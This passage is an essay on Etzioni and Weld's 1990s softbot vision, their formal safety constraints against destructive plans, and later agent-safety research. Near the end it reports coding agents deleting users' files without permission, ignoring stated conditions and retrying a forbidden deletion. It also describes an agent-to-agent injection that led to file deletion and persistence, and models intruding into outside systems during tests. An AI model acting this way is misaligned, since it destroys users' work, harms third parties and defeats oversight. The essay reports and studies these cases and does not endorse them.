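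Etzioni and Weld were also right to put novices first. Nielsen had predicted expert users who would spend years learning to communicate with computers. He now scores that prediction 25 out of 100, because people can use a chatbot in a language they already speak. He cites a study of 5,172 customer-support workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average, but by roughly 30% among the newest and least skilled. Those workers used the assistant for help with their job and did not delegate the job to it, so the study supports the point about novices more than the one about delegation.

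The number of people using chat assistants does not reveal how many of them delegate tasks. Agents that do errands on a computer work in a loop. A model examines the screen and chooses a click or some text to type, a second program performs the action, and the model looks at the screen again. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, gave 31 people simple tasks to do with two such products, OpenAI's Operator and a rival named Manus. Most of the attempts succeeded and people were generally impressed, but they ran into five problems:

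- They misjudged what the agents could do.
- The agents presumed their trust without having earned it.
- The agents did not adapt to different ways of working together.
- The agents produced too many messages.
- The agents were poor at recognising their own limits.

These are mostly failures in how agents communicate, not in how they click and type. They matter because Etzioni and Weld considered delegation worthwhile only if stating a goal is easier than doing the job. A person who has to read a stream of updates and guess what the agent can do may save little effort.

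Models have become much more capable since that study. By 2026, Nielsen was describing people who delegated software changes, research reports and browser errands to agents, with coding agents working for twenty minutes while their users did something else. He also noticed that designers were restoring the protections of the old Macintosh interface, including visible progress, undo, and a request for approval before any irreversible action. Shneiderman was wrong about whether people would want agents, but right about the controls they would need.

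Etzioni was cautious too, although by 2026 he had co-founded Vercept, a company that makes agents, and had little reason to exaggerate their faults. He told GeekWire that he had followed ChatGPT's instructions from one browser window to another until he asked it, "Do you work for me, or do I work for you?" He thought people could now delegate small, specific workflows, but one request might save an hour and a half of work while a nearly identical one produced garbage. "We haven't achieved artificial reliability," he said, and he thought it was still some way off.

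He said this early in the year, and later models may well handle the requests that failed. But even with a higher success rate, people will still have to supervise agents unless they can tell in advance which requests will go wrong, or mistakes are rare and minor enough to ignore. The 1995 forecast was for "reliable" agents, and agents are not yet reliable for errands in general.

### What replaced the hand-written models

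Etzioni and Weld ended with a list of research challenges: safety, planning with incomplete information, communication, learning, and perception. Language models have brought progress on the last four, largely by replacing the knowledge that the Softbot's programmers had to write by hand.

The Softbot could use a service only if someone had described it in the program's formal language. It concentrated on structured services, such as package tracking and stock quotes, so that it didn't have to understand prose. Such designs assume that computers can act intelligently only on information that people have organised for them, which Nielsen calls the "schema fallacy". Language models instead learned from huge amounts of ordinary, disorganised text. Nielsen admits that neither of his papers mentions machine learning. Etzioni and Weld did better, because they hoped programs would learn the rules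 that guided the Softbot planner's search, and predicted that it could then handle many more goals.

When planning, language-model agents handle incomplete information in the same basic way the Softbot did, by acting, looking at the result and then deciding what to do next. They no longer need hand-written rules to find a promising step, but language models have no built-in equivalent of the Softbot's useful record of where its knowledge was complete. If someone asks for all of a researcher's reports, an agent may check every source, or it may stop early and say it has finished. The Softbot's failures were easier to predict because it could use only services that someone had described to it.

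Communication has probably improved the most. Etzioni and Weld wanted people to be able to refine a request in conversation, and thought this would require agents to share large stores of common-sense knowledge in coded form. Models acquired enough of that knowledge from text to discuss a request in plain language, which the Softbot could not do. Etzioni and Weld also wanted agents to be able to tell one another about new vocabulary or a third agent's abilities. The Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic released in late 2024, does part of this by letting models connect to new tools and data sources. Conversation among agents is less mature. Moltbook, a social network for bots, attracted 1.6 million agents in one weekend. Etzioni told GeekWire it was overhyped but took it as a sign that agents would eventually interact on a large scale.

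Learning has developed differently from how Etzioni and Weld expected. They wanted an agent to adapt to its user, and Maes built agents that did so by tracking what one person read. A language model does most of its learning before the user starts using it, from text written by millions of other people. Assistants can now store some information about a person, but Nielsen complains that people still have to repeat things the assistants should already have on record.

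For perception, Etzioni and Weld wanted agents that could extract facts from loosely organised documents, perhaps with image processing. The agent built by Etzioni's company, Vercept, does this with the whole screen, reading the text and finding the buttons. Etzioni prefers this to connecting programs through special interfaces or scraping web pages, a "rickety infrastructure" that breaks whenever something changes. The agent depends on computer vision, although in 1993 he had recommended softbots partly because they let researchers avoid the problem of vision.

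### Websites that turn agents away

The article's list of challenges omits the possibility that website owners might not want agents to use their sites. Etzioni's group met this problem within months, since search engines had reason to block MetaCrawler for removing their advertisements. Requests from the central MetaCrawler were easy to recognise and block, but Selberg and Etzioni saw that if each user ran a copy on her own machine, its requests would be almost impossible to tell from a person's.

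Online shops had another reason to object. When Doorenbos and colleagues tried the price-comparison agent BargainFinder at eight stores, it worked at three, was blocked by three, and at the other two failed to find products that a person could find by hand. Brown and Duguid argue that even a good shop might refuse agents because they compare prices well but judge quality and service badly, so a shop that spends money on either may lose customers to one that doesn't. Doorenbos and colleagues hoped that agents would eventually become so valuable that shoppers would demand stores built to accommodate them.

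A company can also let agents in and try to influence what they find. Brown and Duguid point out that American Airlines had subtly weighted SABRE, the reservation system in Etzioni and Weld's own example, in favour of its own flights. Even a complete list may be ordered to suit its owner. Payment creates a similar problem. Weber describes how Siri's founders planned, before Apple bought the company, to earn commissions on transactions such as hotel bookings. Commissions would have given hotels a reason to welcome the agent, but also given its makers a reason to favour hotels that paid more.

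A dispute between Amazon and the AI search company Perplexity has put the question of access before the courts. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. In March 2026 a court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site, and in August an appeals court lifted the ban, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer-hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. They reasoned that the user, rather than Perplexity, was accessing the site. This resembles Selberg and Etzioni's 1995 idea of treating an agent's requests as the user's own. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology",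 as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concluded that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar such agents. That conclusion is too broad, because the court decided only whether to keep a temporary ban. Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) noted in August that the lawsuit was continuing. Lifting the ban also does not require Amazon to make its pages easy for an agent to use.

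## Why did they warn that a powerful agent could be dangerous, and were they right?

The 1995 article's list of research challenges ends with "softbot safety systems". Etzioni and Weld wrote that a powerful agent would be "more dangerous than desirable" without some guarantee that it would respect its owner's goals and interests. They feared that an agent would harm its owner by accident while carrying out the owner's orders, not that it would rebel or act out of malice.

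Etzioni and Weld devote only two sentences of the survey to this warning, but they had explained their reasoning in a 1994 article on the Softbot's interface. There they compared the program to a table saw, which can slice through a tendon. All software needs some safety features, and the Macintosh already did not let users reformat its startup disk. More powerful tools need more protection, and they thought the greatest danger came from the Softbot's ability to plan.

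Researchers call a planner "sound" if every plan it produces is guaranteed to achieve the goal. Soundness does not protect the user, because many plans may achieve the same goal with different side effects. Etzioni and Weld's example was the order "Reduce disk utilization below 90%." A planner could obey by deleting irreplaceable files written in LaTeX, the format many computer scientists use for their papers, without first copying them to tape. To the planner, this is as good as any other way of freeing the space. They wanted the Softbot to have four qualities:

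- **Safe:** it refuses to make destructive changes.
- **Tidy:** it leaves things as close as possible to how it found them, for example by recompressing files after searching them.
- **Thrifty:** it limits its use of valuable resources.
- **Vigilant:** it blocks human actions that would have unintended consequences.

### Rules that outrank orders

Weld and Etzioni (1994) turned safety and tidiness into formal rules in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which must put protecting humans above obeying them.

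Weld and Etzioni considered several other methods. Scoring every possible state of the world would make the agent look for the best plan instead of an acceptable one, which could mean examining every plan. Proving each action harmless before taking it would also be too slow. Programmers could make a simpler, reactive agent safe by hand, but they would have to repeat the work for every goal and every user with a different idea of harm. Weld and Etzioni settled on a more limited language of rules that ordinary planners could handle.

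A dont-disturb constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false. One of their examples protects files that have no backup:

dont-disturb( written-to-tape(*f*) ∨ is-file(*f*) )

Here *f* stands for any file and ∨ means "or", so every file must either be on tape or still exist. To define the constraint exactly, let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ describe it after the plan's *j*th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every action *j* and every way θ of replacing the variables in *C* with particular objects,

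if W₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then Wⱼ ⊨ *C*θ

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on the right follows from the description on the left. Whatever was true at the start must still be true after each step. The agent only has to avoid new violations, so if the rule is to keep Gore's files private, it doesn't have to hide a file that everyone could already read. The rules can never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing obeys them all.

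A restore constraint is weaker because it applies only after the last action, *n*. It also makes an exception for the user's goal, *G*:

if W₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then Wₙ ⊨ *C*θ or *G* ⊨ ¬*C*θ

With restore(compressed(*f*)), the agent may unpack old mail files to find a message but must compress them again afterwards, unless the user asked for an unpacked file. In Weld and Etzioni's scheme, dont-disturb constraints thus override the user's goal, which in turn overrides restore constraints.

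### Four ways to avoid a harmful deletion

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of its effects with each dont-disturb constraint and works out when the effect would violate it. If a violation is possible, the planner must use one of four repairs:

1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new harm and the planner can add it.
2. **Confront.** If the effect happens only under a certain condition, the planner makes sure that the condition is false when the action runs.
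3. **Evade.** If the constraint allows an alternative, such as having a copy on tape, the planner makes that alternative true.
4. **Refuse.** The planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to achieve the goal.

Suppose the Softbot is trying to get disk use below 90% and considers deleting a file with the UNIX command *rm paper.tex*. The file is not on tape, so deleting it would violate the constraint. The planner cannot disavow the effect, because the file exists at the start, or confront it, because *rm* deletes the file unconditionally. It can evade the problem by copying the file to tape first, or refuse to delete it and look for something else to remove. If there is no tape drive and nothing else will free enough space, the agent has to turn down the order.

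Each check takes little computation, and its time grows in proportion to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. It is harder to predict how the constraints will affect the search for a plan. Ruling out actions may shorten the search, but it may also make the planner search much deeper or never stop.

To be tidy, the planner would first find a safe way to achieve the goal and then add steps to clean up. Cleaning may also make a mess, as when someone wipes a counter and gets crumbs on the floor, so the planner has to check those steps too. It might also choose an action whose mess it cannot undo, even though another action would have made none. Weld and Etzioni had not encountered this last problem in the cases they investigated, and thought this was because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

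They made less progress on thrift and vigilance. Finding the plan that uses the fewest resources might again require examining every plan. They saw the question "Do you *really* want to delete all your files?" as a primitive form of vigilance, and guessed that users would find more of it "extremely annoying". An agent that tried to prevent every accident might also spend all its time looking for danger.

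### What the rules could not cover

The method assumed that the agent started with complete and correct information, that nothing else changed the world, and that every action had predictable effects. But the Softbot's designers had built it to work on machines that other people were also using, and to gather information as it went along. If a colleague edited "paper.tex" after the Softbot had copied it to tape, deleting the file would destroy the only current version. The Softbot also couldn't tell whether deleting a directory was safe if it didn't know what was inside.

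Weld and Etzioni considered these assumptions the most important to weaken. They also wrote in 1994 that their safety ideas were "as yet unimplemented", so the Softbot was then acting on real systems without the protection they thought it needed.

Even if an agent has perfect information, somebody has to think of the harms in advance. An agent could obey the backup constraint and still erase the contents of every file, because emptying a file does not delete it. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) cited the 1994 paper as an example of listing constraints explicitly, which they called "both labor-intensive and brittle". They wanted agents to have a general tendency to avoid side effects, especially irreversible ones.

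To test for this, Leike and colleagues built a small grid in which a box stands between an agent and its goal. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box somewhere it can't be moved back from. A longer route leaves the box movable. The agent's reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly, while a hidden score also penalises it for trapping the box. Two learning algorithms did poorly on tests of this type, as the researchers expected, because neither had a way of detecting what the reward left out.

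A general rule against side effects has problems too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that an agent penalised for every change to its environment would also try to stop changes caused by nature or people. Weld and Etzioni avoided this problem only by assuming that the agent was the sole cause of change. An agent also needs to know which changes are bad. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of a robot that sees the scratch it has made on a wall but does not know that anyone minds.

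### Who answered the call to arms

Weld and Etzioni described their paper's main contribution as a "call to arms", and a few researchers responded. Golden (1998), a member of the Softbot group, addressed incomplete information in *Leap Before You Look*, which describes a planner named PUCCINI. A user could let PUCCINI change something as long as it restored the original value by the end, an option similar to a restore constraint. A user could also label something "hands-off", which prohibited PUCCINI from changing it at all. Unlike the planner in the 1994 proposal, PUCCINI could look for information it was missing.

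Agents that learn create another difficulty, because they may stop obeying a rule after they adapt. Diana Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) used "Never delete a user's file" as an example of a rule precise enough to test. Her agents would check whether they still obeyed such rules after adapting, and would limit their learning or repair themselves to keep obeying them.

Pynadath and Tambe (2001) dropped the assumption that actions have predictable effects. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, they used Markov decision processes, in which an action can have several outcomes with different probabilities and the agent tries to maximise its expected reward. They added four types of constraint that forbid or require certain behaviour, proved that their algorithm enforced them, and reported results from a real-world deployment. This was a substantial advance on the earlier proposal, which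 had not been implemented. But the proof covers only the constraints someone has supplied, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid a harm nobody listed.

By 2022 planning researchers had returned to the problem, apparently with little awareness of the 1994 paper. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) studied conditions that must stay false throughout a plan, which closely resemble dont-disturb constraints. Their planner learns to recognise states from which it can no longer avoid the forbidden condition. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) called incomplete goals an overlooked topic in classical planning and did not cite Weld and Etzioni.

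Their main example is a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory and can clean up only part of the spill. The oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. An ordinary planner made 17 changes that were not part of its goal and blocked all three of the animals' possible goals. A planner that minimised the number of changes made 13 but still blocked all three. A planner that took the animals' goals into account blocked only one, although it needed 38 seconds to find a plan instead of half a second. The number of changes is therefore a poor measure of harm. But the researchers had to supply the animals' goals by hand, much as Weld and Etzioni's users would have had to supply constraints.

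In a companion paper, *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and Muise considered why people leave things out of the goals they specify. One reason they gave is that untrained users expect a machine to fill the gaps with common sense, as another person would. Klassen and his colleagues thought this expectation might grow if people could instruct planners in ordinary language.

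### Deleted files in 2026

People now give agents such instructions every day, and some have lost files as a result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper about filesystems designed for agents, lists complaints from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. While cleaning up a project, the agent deleted one user's entire home directory because its command contained a tilde, which the UNIX shell replaces with the location of that directory. While another user slept, the agent deleted 11 hours of computed results without permission and restarted the job. A third user asked it to remove a directory only if it was empty, but it deleted the directory along with files that had no duplicates.

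The order to clean up a project is very close to the 1994 order to free disk space, but the causes of failure are somewhat different. Weld and Etzioni imagined a planner that understood its commands perfectly but did not know which files mattered. Some of the agents in these complaints had that problem and also misjudged what a command would do or ignored a condition the user had stated, errors that a sound planner was supposed to rule out.

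Such complaints are evidence that the accidents Etzioni and Weld feared happen in ordinary use, but not of how often agents destroy data, since few people file a report when a cleanup goes well. Whether this makes an agent "more dangerous than desirable" depends on its user. A programmer with good backups may reasonably accept an occasional deletion, but someone without them could lose more work in a minute than the agent had saved them in months.

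Language models have one clear advantage over the 1994 proposal, because they often recognise a possible harm that nobody listed. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a to-do file. The agent opens the file, finds unresolved questions from the week's debugging, and learns that the deletion is irreversible. It then asks whether the user is sure, without needing a rule about to-do files.

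The user tells the agent to "just handle it" without asking. The agent deletes the file and saves a note that the user prefers "decisive action without confirmation prompts". A remark about one unimportant file has become a general preference that could affect much riskier jobs. A dont-disturb constraint would not weaken in this way, because no order can override it, but it would also be a nuisance for a user who wanted the file gone.

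Weld and Etzioni were right that people would tire of requests for confirmation, a common safeguard. One user in the list of complaints repeatedly approved the deletion of configuration files without reading the prompts. Another pointed out that the notifications did not show the command awaiting approval, so a person away from the screen could not make an informed decision.

Telling an agent not to do something is also a weaker safeguard than making it unable to do it. One agent tried to repeat a deletion immediately after its user had forbidden it, and another edited a file in a mode that was supposed to be read-only. Weld and Etzioni built their constraints into the planner, so it could never include a forbidden action in a plan. The nearest modern equivalent would be a check outside the model, such as a filesystem that blocks the deletion of any file that has no backup.

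### Planted instructions and harm to outsiders

When Etzioni and Weld gave their warning in 1995, they assumed that an agent's orders came from its owner. This was reasonable for the Softbot, which received its goals through forms and used services that its programmers had described. A sentence on a web page could not become one of its goals. A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, so attackers can plant instructions in a page, hoping that an agent will follow them. This technique is called prompt injection.

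Etzioni recognised this danger by 2026, when he told GeekWire that Moltbook, the social network for bots, was a "security nightmare". Its agents ran on people's own computers and had access to private information, while reading posts that nobody controlled.

Agents can also mislead one another. In a test described in *Mind Viruses* (2026), one agent persuaded another to delete its user's files, including passwords, a budget and the draft of a paper. The second agent then copied the instructions into the file that defined its character, so that they would persist. Both agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced. The test was a single conversation, so it does not measure how often such an attack would succeed.

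Weld and Etzioni did not have attacks like this in mind, but their constraints would help against some of them. A dont-disturb constraint depends on what an action would do, regardless of who suggested it, so the rule about backups would have protected the draft. That rule would not have stopped an agent from sending the passwords to a stranger, which would need a different rule.

The 1995 article also mentions only harm to the agent's owner. The 1994 paper opens with a broader example, a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway, where other people would be hurt. This earlier warning has aged better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The owners of those systems had given the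 models no orders and had no chance to set constraints. A planner that considers other people's goals, like the one Klassen and colleagues tested, could help in principle, but it would first have to know that those people existed. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation.

### Did people reject unsafe agents?

Weld and Etzioni also predicted in their 1994 abstract that "society will reject autonomous agents" unless there is a credible way to make them safe. So far, this has been mostly wrong. Programmers have let agents run commands on their own machines without anything like the guarantee that Weld and Etzioni wanted, and some approve those commands without reading them. People also connected their agents to Moltbook despite its security problems.

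A more generous reading is that many users find backups, undo and approval prompts credible enough as safeguards. People seem most willing to delegate small jobs and software changes, where they can often reverse a mistake. But agents are also more reliable at such jobs, so fear of harm may not be what holds people back elsewhere. Weld and Etzioni also meant the prediction to persuade other researchers to work on safety, which may explain why they stated it so strongly.

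In 1994 Etzioni and Weld called programs like the Softbot "internet power tools" to argue for safety features. Etzioni still uses the comparison, but in 2026 he used it to calm some of the more dramatic talk about AI. He rejected Mustafa Suleyman's claim that AI was a new digital species, and told GeekWire that agents were "Power tools, but still tools". The comparison fits the way people have adopted agents, since carpenters also use table saws that they know can injure them, but it fits the danger less well. A table saw cuts only where the carpenter guides the wood, while Etzioni and Weld worried most about the Softbot's freedom to choose its own way of carrying out an order.
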